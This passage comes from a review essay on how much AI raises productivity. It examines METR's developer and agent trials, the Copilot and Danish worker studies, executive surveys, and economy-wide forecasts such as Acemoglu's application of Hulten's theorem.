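METR (2026) considers its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's effect on these developers, because the missing developers and tasks were probably those with the largest gains. Interviews with developers also led METR to believe that AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before. METR says that this selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

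One bias could have pushed the estimate the other way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* warns that people who know they are missing out on a helpful tool may put in less effort, which inflates the tool's apparent benefit. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone who feels that way may well work slowly without it. The guidelines also describe the opposite reaction, in which people without the tool work harder to prove they can keep up. METR is probably right about the direction of the overall bias, but the data can't confirm it.

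### An outside reanalysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine how much the effect varied. Across all 57 developers, AI shortened tasks by 6%. It shortened tasks by 12% where developers had predicted, before the random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. This fits METR's belief that the withheld tasks had larger gains. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying others, because it produced a bigger difference, and did not estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

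TFD also used a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the highest for any developer was 25%.

TFD then roughly adjusted for the missing data by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that savings were about 7 percentage points larger on the missing tasks, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the 25% saving. Under these assumptions, AI saves about 20% of the time, which is a 25% gain in output per hour. TFD deliberately chose values that would give a large effect and does not offer the result as a best guess.

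Even so, 20% is not an upper limit, because the method only uses savings seen in the trial. A task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it has a saving of 90%, far outside that range. If the trial left out many such tasks, the true effect could be much larger.

### What METR could do instead

METR lists six ways to measure productivity from now on. The most direct is to run shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps pay more, so that fewer people refuse to take part or hold back tasks. This keeps the control group, but short experiments capture less of ordinary work, and the cost rises as AI improves. At $150 an hour, a developer doing a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would cost $300 with AI and $3,000 without. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence,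 but it suggests that recruiting a control group could become expensive.

Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for every task would probably drive away still more people. Observational studies cover far more people and don't require anyone to give up AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from about 700 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Lines of code rose by 12% with coding assistants, an increase that could be due to chance, and by 30% with agents. These data are more current than those from most trials, but the firms were not randomly assigned to adopt the tools. If firms adopt agents when they are about to start a big project, some of the 30% increase comes from the project.

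METR suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers instead of workers, hoping their answers will be less biased. It would also like to take AI away from some respondents for a month to see whether they value it as much as they claim.

Tests of AI working alone don't require recruiting people, but they leave out the workers whose productivity is in question. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. Such scores can therefore overstate how useful an agent is. The tests also become less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

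The remaining option is to give everyone the same task. Participants then can't hold back the work that suits AI best, but they also can't use the knowledge of their own projects that made METR's earlier trials realistic.

### Trials of agents in 2026

Researchers have begun to use fixed tasks to test agents. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (June 2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with an agent's help assigned at random. They finished faster with the agent and recovered better when they got stuck. The gain was statistically significant, but a sample of five people can't show whether it holds in other fields. Nobody had independently verified the papers' results, so the experiment measured how quickly people finished but not whether their reproductions were correct.

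Other researchers compare people who use one model with people who use a newer one, instead of including a control group without AI. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, recommends this because people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI. It estimates that testing a new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot of this design. Participants were randomly assigned to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a time saving of 45%. The two models were released within about half a year of each other, and Merali's trend predicts a saving of about 4% over that period.

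The pilot doesn't prove that Merali's trend is wrong by a factor of ten. The program's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that help, which isn't possible with a client memo. The measure may also exaggerate the difference between the models. If the last few hours of work add little, a slightly better model can reach the same result hours sooner. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows how much Fable 5 improved on Opus 4.6, but not how much either model added to a person working alone.

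Repeating such comparisons with each new model could keep the evidence more current. METR (2026) reports that a randomized trial of AI assistance in biology cost $1.9 million, but most of the cost was fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. In principle, researchers could multiply the gains from successive models to estimate the total gain over working without AI.

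The tasks people do at work change as the models improve. Engineers spent a lot of time writing basic web page components by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely automated that work, and then they moved on to other things. AI companies also train new models on tasks that are easy to check, which are the same ones researchers tend to choose for experiments. A chain of experiments, each comparing a new model with the one before it, could therefore show a much larger gain than engineers get in their own work.

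## From faster tasks to more productive firms

AI can speed up some of a worker's tasks a lot and raise their overall productivity much less, because the other tasks take as long as before. Suppose AI doubles a worker's speed on tasks that fill 16 hours of a 40-hour week. Those tasks now take 8 hours, the other 24 hours of work don't change, and the week's work takes 32 hours. Output per hour has risen by 25%. Even if AI did the 16 hours of work instantly, the rest would still take 24 hours, and output per hour would rise by only 67%.

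In general, if AI multiplies speed by k on tasks that fill a share p of the hours, output per hour rises by

1/(1 − p + p/k) − 1

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. It gives the limit on how much faster a program can run when programmers speed up only one part of it. The table lists the gain for several values.

| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Four times as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
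|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% | 43% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 67% | 150% | 257% | 400% |

Doubling the speed of 80% of a job raises output as much as making 40% of it instantaneous. Once AI is fast at some tasks, extending it to others therefore helps more than making it even faster at the same ones. This calculation assumes that the worker finishes tasks in the same proportions as before. A programmer who spends the saved hours only on more code will produce more code than the calculation predicts, but the employer gains only if it has a use for the extra code.

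Most workers also lose part of the gain that the formula predicts. In an invented example, the worker with 16 suitable hours remembers to use AI for only half of them, and saves four hours instead of eight. Checking the output takes an hour, which leaves three. One goes into unrequested extra slides and two go into useful work. The worker therefore does 42 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, a gain of 5% instead of a possible 25%. Even those two hours may add nothing if the finished work waits a week for someone else's approval.

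### How much people use the tools

Limited use is the easiest loss to observe. In the largest trial of AI in office work, Microsoft and 66 large firms tested Microsoft 365 Copilot between September 2023 and October 2024. The British civil service also tried this office assistant. Half of the 7,137 participants, chosen at random, received a license for six months. Software logs recorded how participants spent their time, so the trial did not rely on their memory.

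In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the average license holder used Copilot in 41% of the weeks. Ten percent never used it, and only 1.6% used it every week. The share of license holders using it fell from 55% in the first weeks and settled at about 37% by the last two months.

Use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, although all the firms had volunteered to be early adopters. A person's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the person's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents. Training and management may account for the differences between firms, but the researchers could not observe either.

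Senior managers don't use AI much either. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average they used AI for 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. American employees who answered the same question averaged about 1.8 hours. If AI doubled the speed of the work done in those 1.5 hours, an executive would do 41.5 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, about 4% more. This calculation doesn't apply to agents, which can work while the user does something else.

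### Faster email and unchanged meetings

Before the Copilot trial, participants spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A license cut this by 1.3 hours on average. Dillon and colleagues estimate that those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. The Decoder reported savings of about two hours for active users in the same experiment, probably because it counted occasional users as active.

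The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high for two reasons. The calculation attributes the whole difference between the groups to regular users, so any time that occasional users saved inflates the estimate for regular ones. The logs also count an email session as continuing until 15 minutes pass without the person opening another message, so someone who spends the morning writing a report but opens a message every ten minutes appears to spend the whole morning on email. People with Copilot grouped their email into fewer sessions, which would shorten the recorded time even if they read and wrote no faster.

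Other work changed very little. Copilot users replied to about as many email conversations and completed about as many documents as before. They also spent as long in meetings, even though they used Copilot most there. The main exception was documents with several authors. These took 12 days on average, and regular Copilot users finished them about three days sooner, perhaps because Copilot helped them follow their colleagues' edits.

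The researchers' explanation is that people can change how they handle their own email without asking anyone, but shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. The evidence fits this explanation, but others are possible. For example, Copilot can make meetings more useful, so people may move more work into them. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper on 56 firms, found that the number of firms where meeting time fell significantly equaled the number where it rose.

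The median license holder had only one close coworker with Copilot, because each firm could buy at most 300 licenses. The results did not differ significantly for people with more such coworkers, but even in that group only 37% of close coworkers had Copilot. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if a whole department got Copilot and changed its routines together.

Waiting for other people limits a firm's output even when everyone works faster. Suppose a report takes one day to write and then waits four days for a manager's approval. If AI halves the writing time, the report is ready after four and a half days instead of five, 10% sooner. If the manager can approve only ten reports a week and already receives ten, faster writing will lengthen the queue without increasing the number of reports approved. The firm then gains only if it speeds up approvals or gives the writers other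 work.

Some of the time saved on email also did not go to the employer. Of the 3.6 hours that regular users saved, about 0.8 came from email outside their normal working hours. Doing the same email in less time is a productivity gain, and workers benefit from spending less of their evening on it, but neither will show up in the accounts of a firm that pays fixed salaries.

Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms. The finding that meetings and documents did not change is more believable because Microsoft would not have wanted it. The trial is also old, since it tested Copilot in its first year.

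### What Danish workers do with the time

Humlum, of the University of Chicago, and Vestergaard, of the University of Copenhagen, linked Danish workers' survey answers about AI to their earnings. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, including lawyers, accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. The survey, conducted in late 2024, received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces.

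The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that chatbot users in Denmark saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, about an hour a week. Randomized trials in some of the same occupations had found gains of 15% or more. Humlum and Vestergaard offer two explanations for the difference. Trials have concentrated on the occupations where chatbots help most, and many workers lack the favorable conditions of an experiment, such as training and employer support. Both figures could also be right, because the 2.8% is a share of all working hours. A worker who saves 28% of the time on a tenth of the job saves 2.8% overall.

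The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reports how chatbot users spent the time they saved. In a survey that allowed more than one answer, 85% said they moved it to other tasks in their job, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. The survey did not measure the value of the extra work, so the 30% could include someone who spent the saved hour polishing a memo that was already good enough.

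Chatbots also created work. Even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, 12% of users reported a larger workload, and 8% had taken on entirely new tasks. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks people described were reviewing AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Another 26% involved fitting the tools into the workplace, such as writing rules for their use. These are shares of tasks, not hours, so they don't show how much time the checking took.

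Some of this extra work falls on people who don't use AI. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A trial that times only the tool's users would measure the time students save but miss the work added for teachers.

### Pay and hours in the Danish records

To measure effects on pay, Humlum and Vestergaard matched the survey answers to monthly employment records. Chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4% if not, but they had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect on pay.

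The researchers avoided this error by comparing how each group's pay and hours changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The 2025 version followed workers until June 2024 and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The 2026 version followed them until December 2024 and ruled out effects larger than 2%. Pay and hours did not change detectably even for people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change their total hours by more than 2%.

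A null result for pay is weak evidence about productivity, because employers rarely pass on much of a productivity gain to workers. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3% to 7% of the gains reached workers as higher earnings. If AI saves 2.8% of hours, earnings would therefore rise by only 0.1% to 0.2%, and the smallest effect the later version can exclude is at least ten times larger. The records would look the same whether or not the reported savings were accurate, but they do rule out that workers received the full value of the time they reported saving.

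The study also has no data on what the firms produced after 2022, when its company accounts end. If an employer kept its staff on the same pay and hours and got 3% more work out of them, the gain would not appear in these data.

One outcome did change, as chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved to a new occupation. The study can't establish that AI caused the moves, because people who have just changed jobs may find a chatbot especially useful. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but people often change occupation because the new job pays better.

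Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found a different result on pay in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*. Earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in occupations highly exposed to language models. They compared occupations, so their result could reflect anything else that happened to the exposed ones after 2022. The Danish study gives better evidence about the effect of using AI because it compares users with non-users in the same occupation, but it can miss changes that affect both groups equally, such as higher demand for everyone in an occupation. The Danish study's researchers looked for such changes and found that the exposed occupations' share of Danish earnings and hours had stayed stable at 20%.

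### What firms report

Surveys of executives come closer to measuring output, though the answers are still opinions. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, executives reported a gain of 0.29%. In Britain the gain was higher in information and communications (0.8%) and in professional and scientific firms (0.5%), where one would expect AI to help most.

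The 0.29% estimate is less precise than it looks, because executives chose from five ranges and the researchers counted every "small" increase, meaning anything below 5%, as 2.5%. Executives may also fail to notice a gain of 1% among the other things that affect sales. Baslandze and colleagues estimated a larger gain, about 0.6% for 2025 alone. Both estimates are far below the gains of 15% to 50% that trials have found on particular tasks.

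The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expect 2.3%. Yotzov and his co-authors show that executives in these panels predict their own sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately. This record is a reason to take their AI forecast seriously, but predicting next year's sales is easier than isolating the effect of a new technology.

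The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at all levels of their organizations in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty percent of those who used AI in their own work said it had improved their productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organizations using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%.

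Both percentages can be right, because even a tiny saving counts toward the 80%. Profit is also a poor measure of productivity. If every law firm in a city drafts contracts faster and clients negotiate lower fees, the firms are more productive but no more profitable. The cost of the tools also reduces profit, and one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. The 37% counts any contribution, so it could stay the same while the average contribution grew. But the share of organizations that credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant was also unchanged, at about 6%.

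In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents predicted that AI would reduce their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. People who misjudge the effect on jobs may also misjudge the effect on productivity, so the executives' forecast of 1.4% could be too high.

Even an AI company can have difficulty finding the gain in its overall results. Google released its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* in October 2026. That month, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of model capabilities had kept rising steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

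The job-level arithmetic helps explain this result. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, so AI had written the code without removing the need for people's time. Developing a model also involves more than writing code, such as choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them.

However, a steady index doesn't prove that AI had no effect. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress might have slowed without AI. The company's leaders also describe the effect inconsistently. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. He may have been describing newer work, but without a published estimate nobody outside the company can tell.

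### Whether the gains are only late

Many economists reply that it's too early to look for large effects. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably, because firms first had to redesign factories and offices around them. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later described this pattern as a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or falls before it rises.

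The dip occurs because firms spend time on work that statisticians don't count as output. Suppose a company's 100 employees each produce one unit a week. It moves five of them to training colleagues, connecting AI to its records and rewriting procedures. With AI, the other 95 each produce 4% more, so weekly output falls to 98.8 units, or 1.2% less per employee. A year later the five return to their jobs, the new procedures raise everyone's gain to 15%, and weekly output rises to 115 units. Someone who measured the company only in the first year would have concluded that AI made it less productive.

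Several findings fit this account. In the Copilot trial, workers changed the habits they controlled but not shared routines. In Denmark, 26% of the new AI-related tasks consisted of fitting AI into the workplace, the kind of investment the J-curve describes. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 7% where employers did none of this. Humlum and Vestergaard interpret their results as the early part of such a curve.

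But by the end of 2024, the Danish workplaces that had invested the most showed no difference in employment or early-career jobs, and chatbot users there earned no more than would otherwise be expected. This weakens the argument for later gains only a little, because two years is a short time and neither jobs nor pay measures output. A better test would compare output per employee at firms that reorganized early and firms that reorganized late. The early firms should pull ahead if the argument is right, and if they haven't done so within a few years, it will be much less convincing.

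The available comparisons of firms are suggestive at best. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the organizations with the largest profits from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey has an interest in this finding because it advises companies on such redesigns. Most redesigns also had not yet led to large profits from AI. There were 92 respondents in the first group and 1,429 in the second, so about 68 and 357 respectively worked at organizations that had redesigned their workflows. Only about one in six of those 425 reported large profits from AI, compared with 2% of respondents at organizations that had not redesigned their workflows.

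British data also leave cause and effect unclear. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI. That could mean AI is starting to help, or that well-run firms both grow faster and try new tools sooner.

The history of electricity may also be a poor guide to how long the delay will last. Factories had to replace machinery and buildings, while most office workers can start using a chatbot on the computer they already have. Dillon and colleagues make this point about equipment but still expect the full gains to require changes to the organization. Firms can make such changes faster than they can rebuild factories, but a large company can take years to agree on who approves what and who is responsible for an AI's mistakes.

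National statistics are just as hard to interpret. Imas saw signs of a gain in revised American figures, which would support the idea that the benefits were merely late. But surveys by Bick and his co-authors imply that the share of American working hours saved by AI rose by only about half a percentage point in the year to early 2026. Even if workers had turned all of that additional time into useful output, it would have added only about half a point to national productivity growth, which often varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons.

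## Economy-wide forecasts built on trial results

Economists can't yet measure how much AI adds to productivity from national statistics, so they have forecast the gain by scaling up results from a handful of studies. Acemoglu, an MIT economist, expects less than 1% over ten years, while Merali gets about 20% with nearly the same formula. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI will affect, which the studies did not measure. Most of the rest comes from the size of the time savings they use and how they convert those savings into productivity gains.

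### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asked whether predictions such as Goldman Sachs's 7% rise in global output were plausible. He estimates the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. His formula is a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

rise in TFP = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

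If tasks that account for 10% of the economy's costs become 20% cheaper, total production costs fall by 2%. For small gains, this is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy instead of one worker's week. Acemoglu works out the share of costs affected and the size of the savings in four steps.

1. **Exposed tasks.** Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could take over. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed if the answer is more than half. Weighted by wages, exposed work comes to 20% of the total, and he takes this as its share of output.
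2. **Tasks worth automating.** Svanberg and colleagues estimated that automation would pay for 23% of the tasks that computer vision (software that interprets images) could do. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of output.
3. **Labor saving.** He averages the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the 14% from an early version of the customer support study, which gives 27%.
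4. **Total cost saving.** Labor makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks, so the total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

The result is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, a rise in TFP of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise more, by about 0.9% to 1.6%, because firms would also invest more.

The 27% is the average of two studies' results, a 40% time saving and a 14% rise in issues resolved per hour. The 14% rise is equivalent to a 12% time saving, and using that figure lowers the average only to 26%. Treating a rise in output per hour as a time saving causes much larger errors in forecasts that assume larger savings.

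### Which assumption drives the result

The table changes one of Acemoglu's inputs at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input changed | New value | Reason for the new value | Rise in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Labor saving (27%) | 14% | Customer support study alone | 0.34% |
| Labor saving (27%) | 40% | Writing experiment alone | 0.98% |
| Labor saving (27%) | 100% | AI does all the work at no cost | 2.5% |
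| Share exposed (20%) | 60% | A broader measure of exposure | 2.0% |
| Share worth automating (23%) | 50% | Computing costs fall by 22% a year | 1.4% |
| Share worth automating (23%) | 80% | Computing costs fall by 50% a year | 2.3% |

Varying any one input across the range researchers have proposed changes the result about threefold. Acemoglu's labor saving is near the middle of its range, but his two shares are near the bottom of theirs. With both shares at their highest proposed values, AI would affect 48% of output and the gain would be 6.9%. If AI affects only 4.6% of output, no trial result could raise the gain above 2.5%.

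The 23% is the weakest input because it describes computer vision, and Acemoglu acknowledges that applying it to all AI is "not an innocuous step". A factory may need a purpose-built system to inspect parts by camera, but an office can use one chatbot for thousands of writing tasks, so automating office work should be profitable more often. Acemoglu also considers a scenario in which costs fall by 10% a year and the share rises to 30%, which gives a gain of about 0.9%. He doubts that costs will fall much faster, because cheaper chips don't make programming or data cheaper.

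Workers' reports suggest that Acemoglu's inputs are already too low. He assumes a 27% saving on 4.6% of the work, which comes to 1.2% of all labor costs by the end of the decade. In the survey by Bick and his co-authors, American workers said that AI was already saving 2.16% of all working hours in early 2026. Workers do overestimate their savings, and firms don't turn every saved hour into output. But workers would have to exaggerate by a factor of about 1.7 for the true saving to be as small as Acemoglu's figure for the whole decade.

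### Aghion and Bunel's higher estimate

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula. They assume that 60% of output is exposed to AI, that automating half of that is profitable, that automation cuts labor costs by 40%, and that labor makes up 57% of costs. The resulting productivity gain is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The larger exposed share accounts for a factor of 3, the larger share worth automating for 2.2, and the larger labor saving for 1.5. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a page comparing the two papers, also attributes the gap to the inputs.

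Their estimate of labor savings is higher because they include the experiment in which programmers built a web server, which Acemoglu left out as too narrow. They also use 25% for customer support, the gain agents reached after a few months with the assistant. Their 60% exposure figure comes from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require instead of by their tasks.

The weakness in this estimate is that its inputs depend on each other. A broader definition of exposure brings in work that AI helps less, yet Aghion and Bunel apply the savings from writing and programming exercises to all of it. Suppose AI saves 40% of the labor in the first 20% of output but only 7% in the additional 40%. The estimated gain then falls from 6.8% to 3.1%, still well above Acemoglu's figure.

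Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without using trial results, which they repeated in a later opinion article, *Ignore the doomsayers*. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when European industry adopted electricity and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom, so they expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year. They attribute the whole acceleration in each period to one technology. The economist Jonathan Haskel uses trends in software and data investment to estimate that AI will add up to 1 point a year in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe, according to the abstract of a talk at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute.

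### Anthropic's projection from chat logs

Anthropic applied Hulten's theorem to the time savings that Claude had estimated from 100,000 chats. It weighted each task by Claude's estimate of its share of working time in an occupation, and each occupation by its share of American wages. It assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the chats. It also assumed that after ten years everyone would use AI for every task seen in the chats, but that the models would not improve. Under these assumptions, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth, equivalent to 1.08 points of TFP growth, about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

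The gap between Anthropic's projection and Acemoglu's comes mainly from the size of the time saving, unlike the gap between Aghion and Bunel's forecast and Acemoglu's. Anthropic measures each gain as the natural logarithm of the speedup, so an 80% time saving, which makes a task five times as fast, counts as 1.61, or six times Acemoglu's 0.27. A total gain of 18% over ten years then implies that the observed tasks fill about 11% of paid working time, a little over twice the share that Acemoglu assumes. With Acemoglu's 27% time saving, Anthropic's projection would fall from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 0.35.

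Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Their correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is reasonable evidence that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones. It doesn't validate the 80% figure, which also depends on how long the work takes with AI. Claude also tended to overestimate task times.

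Anthropic (2026) later revised the projection by multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on that kind of task. This lowered it from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for requests that companies' own software sends to Claude.

Anthropic then allowed for bottlenecks, meaning tasks that AI doesn't speed up and that other work can't replace. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the projection falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, including the correction for failures. If workers can easily shift toward the tasks that AI speeds up, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points, without that correction. Most evidence from firms so far fits the bottleneck case better, so the lower figures are more believable for the next few years.

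### Savings that grow as models improve

Acemoglu's average saving of 27% comes from studies of tools from 2020 to early 2023, and he holds it fixed for ten years. In the report on his translation experiment, Merali estimated how much of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model he tested, people would have got from models the size of those in the two studies. He estimated 55% for the customer support model and 73% for the writing model. Dividing each study's saving by its percentage raises the average to 40% and Acemoglu's result to about 1%.

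If task times fell by 8% a year, as in Merali's later trend, the labor saving would rise from 27% to 68% after ten years. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the productivity gain would be 1.7%. His assumption that savings stay fixed therefore lowers his estimate by a factor of at most about 2.5, if the trend holds.

Merali gets a much larger figure, 19.9%, from the same trend. He starts with the finding that participants with AI earned 81% more per minute, then adds five years of progress, which raises the gain to 175%. He also drops the 23% because, he argues, running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. His calculation is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57.

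The 175% is a gain in output per hour, but Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time, and using that figure reduces the result from 19.9% to 7.2%. Using logarithms, as Anthropic does, would give 11.5%. Which method is appropriate depends on whether firms keep doing each task in the same proportion or do more of the tasks that have become cheaper.

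The 81% is also doubtful as a starting point. Participants took about 25 minutes on average with AI and about 27 without it, a 6% saving that could be due to chance. A few very fast participants probably pulled up the average pay per minute, as may have happened with the productivity scores in the trial of o1-preview and Vincent AI. Starting from a 6% saving and applying the 8% trend for five years gives an economy-wide gain of 4.3%, or 1% if the 23% is put back.

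### Whether the studied tasks are typical

For trials, researchers choose tasks that are short and easy to grade, and Acemoglu argues that AI does better on these than on most work. He therefore sorted the tasks exposed to AI into easy and hard, partly by the verbs in their descriptions. "Draft", "record" and "classify" indicate easy tasks, while "advise", "diagnose" and "represent" indicate hard ones. By this standard, most of the legal trials tested the easy part of a lawyer's job.

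About 73% of the exposed work turned out to be easy. Acemoglu assumed that AI would save 7% of labor costs on hard tasks, half the customer support figure, which lowers the total gain to 0.53%. No study supports the 7%, but the total gain would still be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard tasks.

Choosing among published results can also bias the average. The supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, lists seven studies with an average gain of 37%, or 57% after they convert time savings into output per hour. They assume 30% in their own forecast and call this conservative. One of the seven is the Boston Consulting Group experiment, which they enter as a 39% gain. That number is the improvement in grades on product development work, so it measures quality, not output. The average excludes the experiment's business case, on which AI led consultants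 to the wrong answer.

### Quality, new tasks and science

Acemoglu ignores improvements in quality, so his estimate is too low where AI produces better work. There is no good way to correct this, since an 18% rise in quality grades doesn't show how much more a customer would pay.

He also leaves out tasks that exist only because of AI. He thinks these could raise productivity more than faster work on old tasks does, but warns that some, such as deepfakes and manipulative advertising, would do harm. He illustrates the harm with a study in which college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using social media while others did, but also $19 a month to make it disappear for everyone. He calculates that if AI added activities of this kind worth 2% of GDP, people would be worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption.

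Faster scientific discovery is the largest omission from these forecasts, because a faster flow of new ideas could permanently raise the growth rate of productivity, while automating existing work raises productivity only once. Acemoglu thought discovery was unlikely to have large effects within ten years. The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), that the forecast would be misleading if many of the gains came in years 10 to 15. Aghion and Bunel also omit discovery, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound.

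### Work done without a person, and newer forecasts

Acemoglu's formula covers work that AI does alone, because it counts cost savings whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. But his 27% saving comes from studies in which a person stayed in charge of every task. If AI did the affected tasks alone, the saving could approach 100%, and the gain would still be only 2.5% unless AI also took over many more tasks.

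Newer models therefore focus on how many tasks AI can do. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, the share of work AI can do rises with the computing power used to train it, until AI can do essentially all work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The researchers choose how fast AI improves, so these are scenarios and not forecasts. Trials of AI assistance can't be used to predict which path the economy will take.

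In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline because economic effects lag behind capabilities.

Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed. In June 2026 he told Fortune that he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said that huge gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, and he doubted that it was near.

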